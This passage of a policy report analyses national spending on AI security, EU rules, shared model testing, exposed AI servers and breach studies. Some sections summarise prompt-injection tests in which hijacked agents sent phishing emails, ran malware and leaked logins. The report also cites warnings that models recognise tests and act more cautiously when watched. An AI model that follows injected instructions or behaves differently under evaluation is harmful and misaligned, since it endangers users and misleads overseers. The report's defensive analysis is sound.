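- long-term research on encryption, secure hardware and defences specific to AI;
- subsidies, tax breaks or purchase commitments for developers that reach a verified level of security.

The experts rated cheaper measures highly for cost-effectiveness. They ranked a free library of security tools and guidance first, standards for red-teaming second and plans for responding to incidents third. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because partnerships require years of coordination.

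Several authors have a financial interest in these recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The declared interests overlap with at least seven of the 18 priorities:

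| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness | Company that could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for red-teaming | | 2 | Irregular |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | | Irregular |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 7 | | Irregular |
| AI security standards | | 7 | Irregular |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 3 | | Watertight AI |
| Risk management for AI agents | 10 | 4 | Watertight AI |
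| Mathematical proof of security properties | 9 | | Watertight AI |

A blank means that the priority was outside the top ten on that measure.

RAND tried to limit the influence of these interests. It gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies. The top priorities on the two lists were a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and the free library. Neither obviously benefits the companies. The case for public money is more credible than the exact ranking, because it follows from the externality in the economic models. The case for red-teaming standards depends more on the judgement of a small workshop that a red-teaming company helped design.

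A government also cannot use the rankings to work out how much to spend. "Cost" in the agenda means effort, including organisational complexity and the difficulty of coordination, and the cost-effectiveness scores do not translate into pounds or dollars.

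## Why do some countries spend less than others?

Political choice seems to explain more of the difference in public spending than national wealth or the presence of AI developers. The United States has the most money and the most leading developers, yet Canada and Singapore commit more to their AI institutes relative to GDP. Private spending is concentrated where developers and investors are, so most of it is American. The EU makes companies pay through regulation. Many smaller countries rely on British and American testing, which depends on access that the US government restricted twice in 2026.

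The evidence for any of these causes is limited, because only five countries have usable annual budgets. The incentives that make companies underspend exist in all five, so they cannot explain why Britain spends about 60 times as much relative to GDP as the United States.

### Developers and investors at home

A country without a leading AI developer has few valuable model weights to protect. This explains much of the difference in private spending. If all developers spend the same share of revenue on security, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about 110 times as much as France's Mistral.

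Public spending does not follow the same pattern. Singapore has no leading developer, but if its unconfirmed budget is right, it spends about 40 times as much on its institute, relative to GDP, as the United States does. Depending on foreign developers may even encourage a government to spend more, because it needs something to offer them in return for access. Britain, for example, offers skilled testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that documents published by OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their models, and none that CAISI found. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

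University researchers can contribute less in countries without a large AI developer. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA report that industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one. Academics in these countries can study models whose weights are public, but they need a foreign company's permission to study the rest.

A shortage of venture capital also affects mainly private spending. The United States' share of AI venture capital (75%) is close to its share of security start-up funding (71%), so Europe's shortage of security start-ups looks like part of its general shortage of venture capital. Israel is the exception. Many Israeli founders trained in military intelligence units, and that training is a public investment that does not appear in any AI security budget.

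### Budgets, staff and pay

India's GDP per person is about a thirtieth of America's, so a lack of money is a plausible reason for its low spending. But the government also chose to give Safe and Trusted AI only 0.2% of the budget for its national AI programme.

Tight budgets explain little of the difference in spending among rich countries. Germany has much less public debt than Britain relative to its economy, but it approved an AI security institute more than two years after Britain opened one. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that American federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Yet the $5 billion pledge is 500 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation of $10 million, though it may cover several years. CAISI's appropriation equals about six minutes of the American military's budget, and IFP calculates that its proposed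 $84 million centre would cost slightly less than one hour of it.

Pay limits make it harder for a government to spend the money it has set aside. The ordinary American federal scale is capped at $195,200 in Washington, although IFP notes that NIST can pay senior researchers more under special rules. The British institute adds an allowance to civil service pay and has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, or $194,000. The two limits are almost the same, yet the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Pay alone cannot explain that difference, though American researchers probably give up more by leaving industry. Pay better explains the vacancies at the EU AI Office, which advertised much lower salaries.

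### Growth, defence and who owns the risk

Many governments put economic growth or military strength first. Bego describes a push for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself, and rising investment in defence technology. Italy's venture capital fund and South Korea's industrial AI budget fit this pattern. But a government can fund growth, weapons and security at once, and Bego does not measure whether one displaces another. It is also circular to infer a government's priorities from its spending and then use them to explain that spending.

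Other decisions by the British and American governments give separate evidence of their priorities. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government led by the opposing party kept the institute and later promised it more money.

CAISI also survived a change of party, but with less support. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Neither decision was about saving money, but the same administration asked Congress to nearly triple CAISI's budget. Part of the obstacle to more funding is in Congress, where, according to Transformer, a procedural rule kept the House science committee from authorising more than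 $20 million a year, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) noted that Australia's existing regulators could handle AI in medical devices and aircraft, but that no agency was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. It described a survey of 64 experts on five threats, including misuse of dangerous capabilities and agents that exceed their authority. Depending on the threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts considered the government's measures inadequate. The government announced an institute two months later, though the article may not have influenced that decision. The lack of a responsible agency would help explain low spending, because agencies are unlikely to request money for a risk outside their responsibilities.

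### Does European regulation replace public spending?

The EU spends little public money on AI security for its size, but two of its laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, make companies pay for security themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars, which have their own rules. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties had been due to apply from August 2026.

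| Law | Who has to comply | Main security duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Test the model against attack, protect it and the computers that hold it, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Make the system resist tampering, poisoned data and inputs designed to fool it | 2 December 2027 |
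| AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |

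These rules raise spending only where companies would otherwise have done less. A developer that already protects its model weights well may only need to document what it does, while a robot manufacturer that never planned to issue security updates has to hire engineers or leave the European market. In response to UN Regulation 155, carmakers adapted some older models and withdrew others.

In its 2022 impact assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion in total, about 2% of the affected industries' turnover. The estimate covers everything from smart speakers to accounting software, and the Commission made it before any company had to comply. If only 0.1% of that amount (€29 million) went towards AI and autonomous systems, it would still exceed the €21.2 million SecureAI research call. It is too early to measure any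 effect of the AI Act on high-risk systems because their providers do not yet have to comply.

Regulation also shifts costs between taxpayers, customers and countries. A manufacturer can recover the cost of security by raising its prices. If OpenAI protects its models better to satisfy the AI Act, it will probably pay engineers in California. European users would benefit, but the spending would count as American, so a low European total may understate the protection Europeans get.

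Companies' compliance spending cannot replace all public spending. Regulators need staff who can judge whether a company's defences work, and companies still have little reason to fund research that mostly helps their competitors. Regulation also does not explain low public spending in the United States or India, since neither has a comparable national law.

### Too little money, or poorly allocated money?

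In a white paper on independent research into AI-enabled cyber risks, the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA argue that the main obstacle is how funders allocate money rather than how much they have. This field overlaps with AI security but also includes attackers' use of AI. The two organizations consulted researchers and funders in ten countries.

One possible explanation is that AI security and cybersecurity have separate research communities and funders. Funders of AI safety and security mostly support long-term research on models, while cybersecurity funders support work on networks and known kinds of attack. A proposal to study how an AI agent might break into a hospital's network may not fit either, and reviewers from one field may not understand the other half of the project. Researchers also described proposals that were too applied for a research grant but not developed enough for deployment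 funding. Some had changed their plans to suit the available grants instead of studying what they considered the biggest gaps.

Slow funding makes this worse. Most public research funders issue calls once a year, then screen the proposals, send them to outside reviewers and discuss them in a panel. One American funder gave five months as its best case. British tests in early 2026 suggested that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month wait as when the call opened.

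The white paper describes several remedies that funders have tried in other fields. Funders can reserve a share of their money for risky projects, or treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign that an idea may be original. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has drawn lots among proposals that met a quality threshold. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA found no published example of these methods being used to fund research on AI and cybersecurity.

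However, their evidence also supports the opposing view. Faster decisions cannot help researchers in the G7 countries that do not fund this work. Their comparison between investment in AI capabilities and giving to safety and security also concerns the amount of money, not how funders distribute it. They also have an interest in the diagnosis because they are setting up a programme to coordinate funders.

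IFP argues that the United States needs to spend more, because CAISI's budget would not cover even the limited $26 million centre. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. FAS wants dedicated high-security facilities, while IFP's version budgets little for computing. Support for more capacity extends to the free-market Manhattan Institute, whose magazine, City Journal, published *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026).

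But IFP's proposals show that spending in the United States also depends on how existing funds are allocated. Raising CAISI's appropriation from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the roughly $770 million that IFP considers flexible in NIST's main research account, leaving less for other laboratories. Transformer argues that CAISI lacks authority as well as money, since neither federal agencies nor AI companies have a legal duty to act on its findings.

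The two diagnoses apply to different kinds of work. CAISI tests models with its own staff, so slow grant-making does not affect it. The EU has already set aside money for SecureAI, and researchers are waiting for it to award the grants. The institutes in Germany and Japan offer no outside grants, so the first step there would be to create some.

### Can smaller countries rely on shared testing?

Smaller countries have a good economic reason to share tests. Britain's institute, AISI, warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may complete an attack only when given more computing power during a test, so a poorly funded institute could wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. AISI's website lists priority access to public computing facilities worth more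 than £1.5 billion, which few countries could match.

If five countries each had $6 million a year for testing, they could together pay for IFP's limited centre, though none could fund a quarter of it alone. They would also avoid running the same test five times.

Britain has encouraged this kind of cooperation. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Britain also shares its methods through an international network and agreements with individual countries, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). If one of these partners spends little, that may therefore be a sensible division of labour, provided the partner contributes something and receives the results.

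Most of the models are American, which is the weakness of this arrangement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered allied cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* criticised the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, since it covered a French defender of critical infrastructure but not an American criminal.

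Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but the EU had already learned how little control it had over access. Its officials had to discuss access with the White House as well as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after Anthropic had offered access, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Security arrangements also contributed to the delay. Before the order took effect, Anthropic and ENISA were still working out how the agency would keep the model secure, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported. A government that relies on a foreign model still has to pay for secure computers and staff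 to use it.

Britain's larger budget did not guarantee early access to new models either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Politico, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

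By 12 October Britain had regained early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Governments can withhold test results as well as models. According to the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, the US National Security Agency now runs classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and shares the findings only as it considers appropriate.

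Critics draw different lessons for spending. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious", The Next Web reported. If he is right, extra money for testing could be wasted once access ends. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent safety testing compulsory. The University of Surrey published advice that mid-sized countries should negotiate access between governments instead of through commercial contracts, and invest in skills and AI that they can afford.

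The EU has gone furthest towards compulsory testing, because the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access to models on the European market. But if the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company could not obey both the US and the EU. The EU could fine the company or force the model off the European market, but neither would give European testers access to the model.

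## How secure are the AI and autonomous systems now in use?

Many deployed AI systems lack basic protections such as a login or up-to-date software. In July 2026 the American security company Censys found nearly 268,000 servers running AI software that anyone on the internet could reach, 63% more than nine months earlier. In IBM's 2026 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, more than a fifth reported a breach of an AI model or application. Figures by country are scarce, and most show where servers are rather than how careful a country's companies are.

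### What internet scans find

Censys tries to connect to every address in the public internet's main numbering system and records what software responds. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys looked for 44 AI-related products. Most of the servers Censys found run the software behind chatbots, such as programs that connect a model to a company's databases.

The 63% growth does not mean that AI systems became less secure on average, because companies also installed far more AI software in those nine months and nobody knows how many well-protected servers the scan could not detect. Some servers are also open to the internet on purpose.

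Software versions are better evidence of security. The most common product in the scan was n8n, which automates office tasks by linking AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive. It also stores the passwords and keys for those services. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers and could read the version on 89% of them. Of those, 76% ran a version with at least one recently disclosed flaw rated 9 or higher on a ten-point severity scale. The median server was about four months behind the latest release.

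An outdated version doesn't prove that an attacker could get in, because some flaws matter only with particular settings. But excluding those flaws barely changed the result. Censys sells tools for finding exposed servers, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

Another vendor, Mysterium VPN, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). Only 2% had a standard web login, though some of the others may check users in a different way.

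The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,012 exposed language-model services, more than Censys found a year later when it searched for many kinds of AI software. The difference comes from the search methods, so it does not show that security improved.

### Which countries have the most exposed systems?

Country figures are available for two popular programs, Ollama and OpenClaw. Ollama runs language models on a user's own computer. By default, only that computer can access it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their personal accounts.

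SentinelLABS and Censys ran the longest Ollama scan, which lasted 293 days and is described in *Silent Brothers*. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* gives China's share of the servers. The independent blogger insecurestack used the search engine Shodan to count Ollama servers in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early count for OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count by the security company SecurityScorecard, and Zhao's *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reports an official Chinese count from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security. A blank means the source gives no country figures.

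| Program | Who counted | When | World total | Country figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | 175,108 | China nearly a third |
| Ollama | insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | EU about 7,600, including 3,550 in Germany; China and the United States each have more than Germany |
| OpenClaw | Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | United States first, then China and Singapore |
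| OpenClaw | SecurityScorecard | Early 2026 | 40,214 | |
| OpenClaw | Chinese official centre | March 2026 | Over 200,000 | China about 23,000 |
| OpenClaw | Censys | July 2026 | Over 54,000 | |

SentinelLABS's Ollama total is about seven times insecurestack's, mainly because SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared at any time during the 293 days. It saw 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 servers appeared repeatedly, and that number is close to insecurestack's total for a single month. Insecurestack's total is therefore a better guide to how many servers are exposed at any one time.

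Germany has about 42 exposed Ollama servers per million residents, compared with 17 for the EU as a whole. However, insecurestack links the German figure to cloud companies such as Hetzner and Contabo, which market servers to developers who want to run their own models. If a student in Spain rents a server from Hetzner and leaves it exposed, a scan may count it as German. SentinelLABS found similar clustering elsewhere, with 18% of the American servers in Virginia and 30% of the Chinese ones in Beijing.

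China's share varies by program. It has about a sixth of the world's population, but nearly a third of the Ollama servers in the long scan and only about an eighth of the OpenClaw installations in its own government's count. That count is several times higher than the Western ones, but the Chinese centre counted "internet assets", which may include several addresses for one installation.

Anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can use its computing power for free and, according to insecurestack, can also delete its models or create a new one with hidden instructions. Nearly half the servers in the SentinelLABS scan offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other services. Many open servers may be hobby projects, however. When insecurestack checked 254 servers in nine EU countries, only 8–12% had a model loaded and ready to answer.

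### How agents connect to other services

AI agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server gives the agent tools for tasks such as searching a customer database or sending a payment. If the server does not check who is making a request, a stranger can use the same tools.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how often this happens. The team, from two Chinese universities, used two security search engines to find 28,715 possible servers and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of these, 7,973 replied correctly. The team checked 100 of those by hand and found one mistake.

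Forty-one percent of the working servers offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had meant to keep private, and it let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Servers with a login also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and found at least one flaw in each, with an average of nearly three. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. But the 119 are only 5% of the OAuth servers the team found. The team left out 316 because strict company access controls prevented testing, so the sample probably lacks the best-protected servers.

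### Breaches and missing access controls

Scans show which systems attackers could reach, and surveys add evidence of actual breaches. In a study sponsored by IBM (2026), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025).

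Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% does not apply to organisations in general. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI, which leaves more companies with AI systems that can be breached.

Attackers often got in through the software around the model. Compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces caused 27% of the AI breaches, and badly configured cloud services caused another 27%. Ordinary security teams already know how to fix these weaknesses.

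Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model and its data. Only 40% of all the organisations had any such controls. If exactly 20% of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, that is about 120, of which about 10 had proper controls. About 240 organisations had controls, so by this rough calculation about 4% of them had an AI breach, compared with about 31% of the rest.

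The real difference is probably smaller than reported. An organisation that has just had a breach may decide that its controls were not "proper", and organisations with access controls may be more careful in other ways. IBM also sells security products. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest many of these breaches were preventable.

Some controls are weakening. The share of organisations that required IT department approval to deploy AI fell from 45% to 38% in a year.

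IBM's study covers 16 countries and regions, but few of its AI security results are available by country. India is an exception. In the 2025 edition, 37% of Indian organisations had AI access controls, according to Free Press Journal's *Data Breaches Average Organisational Cost In India Reaches ₹220 Million High*. That is close to the 40% figure for the whole sample a year later, although India's known public spending on AI security is very low.

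### Do organisations check AI tools before using them?

The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that the share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the latest survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% checked them only once, and about a third had no process.

According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries. That is an average of fewer than nine per country, far too few to compare countries. The respondents included senior executives and public-sector security leaders, who probably work for better-protected organisations than most.

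A more representative survey gives a much lower figure for Britain. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of these businesses had any security practices for managing AI's risks, and a third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

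British businesses are not necessarily less careful than those in the World Economic Forum's survey, because most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and a firm that is only considering AI has little reason to have written rules for it yet. Still, the British result shows that a national institute's budget is a poor guide to security at ordinary companies. The AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, but a small firm that connects a chatbot to its customer records still has to set the access rights itself.

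### American and Chinese models under attack

In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing centre, published the clearest official comparison of models from different countries. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI tested how easily AI agents could be hijacked by giving them ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and attacking them with prompt injection. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American models tested. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

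CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The differences are large, but they apply to 2025 models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Models from Alibaba or Moonshot could have done better or worse, and all the developers have since released newer ones. CAISI also has a mandate to assess foreign AI at a time when the American government wants the world to buy American models. Independent laboratories can check CAISI's results, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights.

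The comparison does not show how much anyone spent on security. DeepSeek does not publish a security budget, and it could have spent little, spent money on defences that failed, or concentrated on other risks. CAISI's results also do not measure how well either country's developers protect their servers.

American models can also be hijacked. In a 2025 competition that the company Gray Swan ran with support from the British institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

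Laboratory tests may make models look more secure than they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves more cautiously during tests than in deployment, testers will underestimate the risk.

### Cars and robots

Nobody scans the world's cars and robots the way Censys scans servers, so the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. Three of these cases show how much repair times can vary.

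In 2015 two American researchers took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through its internet-connected entertainment system. They could interfere with the engine and, at low speed, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The researchers had shared their work with the company for about nine months before they made it public. The mobile network operator blocked the route they had used, but the repair was slow because owners had to install the update from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

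In June 2024 researchers found that a flaw in a Kia website for dealers let them locate, unlock and start a car if they knew its number plate. The flaw affected millions of Kias, including most connected models made after 2013, but did not give control of the steering or brakes. Kia fixed the website about two months after the researchers reported the flaw, and owners did not have to do anything.

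Robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree have had several security flaws. In 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in its Go1 robot dog and identified 1,919 robots that had connected to it, some of them at American universities. Unitree shut down the service within days of the publicity. Later that year, some of the same researchers described a Bluetooth flaw that let an attacker take over several newer models, including humanoids. One infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers had reported the flaw in May, but Unitree did not announce that it had completed most of the fixes until the end of September, after they had made the flaw public.

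These three cases show that a central fix is much faster than one that requires millions of owners to act, and that publicity can make a manufacturer act faster. They cannot show whether American, Korean or Chinese machines are the least secure, because researchers choose products that are popular, affordable or interesting, and a manufacturer that nobody has examined has no reported flaws. None of the cases involved criminals.

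### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI tools now find software flaws faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, mostly in ordinary software that other systems, including AI, depend on. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine described a review of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

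Some of the remaining 4,866 may be recent, minor or already repaired without an update to the ledger. But repairs lag because a model can search thousands of files overnight, while a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. The backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them.

A fix protects users only after they install it, which can take a long time. The median n8n server, for example, was 103 releases behind. Censys also tracked four widely used non-AI products, and Hinton describes one of them, the file-transfer software Cleo. Until late October 2024, about 2% of Cleo servers upgraded in a typical month. After the company disclosed a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38%. Once attackers began to exploit the software and a second fix came out, 63% upgraded by January. Use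 of the oldest versions of all four products barely declined over two and a half years.

The 4,866 open reports are a poor measure of danger on their own, because most flaws never cause any known harm. VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even though the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. A company that quickly fixes the few dangerous flaws may be reasonably secure even if many others remain unfixed.

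If the percentage of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total grows, the number exploited also grows. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The percentage covers all software, and there is no separate figure for AI systems.

Attacks on AI may be especially easy to miss because a hijacked agent uses its owner's real accounts, so its actions can look like normal work. Official records won't provide the missing information soon, because Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

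## Does higher spending make deployed systems more secure?

Some security spending makes systems more secure, but when and how an organisation spends seems to matter more than how much. In the strongest study, of Israeli companies, six basic precautions cut the estimated chance that a large, exposed company would have to deal with an attack from 80% to 42%. In American hospitals, security tools bought before a breach were associated with fewer breaches, while tools bought afterwards made no measurable difference. These studies cover ordinary IT and do not test whether countries that spend more on AI security have more secure AI.

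### How low spending could weaken a system

A bank might use an AI agent to answer customers and move money between their accounts. With too few testers, the bank may never discover that a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent send a payment, and with too few engineers, it may leave a known flaw open for months. A filter meant to stop such instructions may fail against a new kind of attack if nobody has tested it against one. If nobody collects and shares reports of attacks, the next bank learns of the flaw only when it loses money too.

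IFP argues that American officials cannot say whether AI systems already running on sensitive government networks have exploitable flaws, because nobody has the resources to test them. The administration wants a centre to which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could patch their systems in time. According to IFP, a CAISI funded at $26 million could do little to help set it up.

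More money makes a deployed system more secure only if it goes to the slowest stage of finding and fixing flaws. Suppose a company's testers find 20 flaws a month and its engineers can repair 10. Hiring more testers would lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws without making the system less vulnerable.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing breach counts is a poor way to test whether spending improves security, because organisations with higher spending often have more breaches, for reasons that have little to do with whether their security works.

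Rich organisations attract more attacks. In an Israeli government survey, more than 80% of large companies in high-risk industries with a big online presence had dealt with an attack in the previous year, compared with 20% of small companies with little online presence (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*). The large companies also have more to spend on security.

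Organisations that spend more on security also detect more of the intrusions they suffer. If one company suffers 10 intrusions and detects nine, while another suffers 12 and detects three, the first records three times as many incidents despite suffering fewer.

Spending also tends to rise after a breach. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes research by Jensen and Paine, who found that municipal governments increased their IT spending over the two years after a cyberattack. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* summarises a study that found the same pattern in companies. A researcher who compares budgets and breaches in a single year could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that security spending causes breaches.

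All three problems apply to countries too. The United States has the most valuable AI companies, probably the largest private security budgets and many of the people who look for breaches. A high American breach count would therefore be weak evidence of whether the spending works.

### What happened in American hospitals

Hospitals are useful to researchers because American law makes them disclose breaches, and an industry database records which security tools they own. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) used these records to compare tools that organisations adopted before a breach with tools they adopted in response to one. The sample covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. The study's hazard model estimates how quickly organisations suffer a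 breach and how that rate varies with their circumstances.

Kwon and Johnson estimated each organisation's spending on security tools from vendors' average prices and the organisation's size. Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while reactive spending had almost no effect (0.2%, well within the margin of error). Because the spending figures are estimates, the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

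Proactive spending reduced breaches less when organisations were under legal pressure to invest. By the same estimates, an extra unit of proactive spending under such pressure cut the breach rate by less than 1%. An organisation that buys a tool to satisfy a regulator may choose the one that is easiest to document. However, legal pressure itself was also associated with fewer breaches, at least among organisations that spent little, so the law may have helped in other ways.

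The comparison is weak because every organisation that invested reactively had already suffered a breach, so it may have been less secure from the start. Kwon and Johnson adjusted statistically for organisations choosing their own approach, but a well-run hospital could still buy tools early and avoid breaches for other reasons, such as better training.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) used more data, covering over 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, but found a less encouraging result. It measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital used. Each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, contrary to the paper's hypothesis, and the association did not weaken over time.

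Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically. A symbolic adopter might install an intrusion detector to reassure regulators but never train anyone to read its alerts, while a substantive adopter makes the tool part of its daily work. In their model, the chance of a breach rose steeply for symbolic adopters. By 2013 it was 38 percentage points higher than for substantive adopters, whose risk had levelled off after 2006. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and part of small hospital groups.

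The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Angst and colleagues could not observe how hospitals used their security tools. Their model sorted hospitals into two groups by how breach risk changed over time, and the researchers then labelled the group with rising risk "symbolic". The sharp difference in breaches between the groups therefore partly results from this sorting. Extra tools also did not reduce breaches in the other group, the "substantive" adopters, although Angst and colleagues describe security investment as effective for that group.

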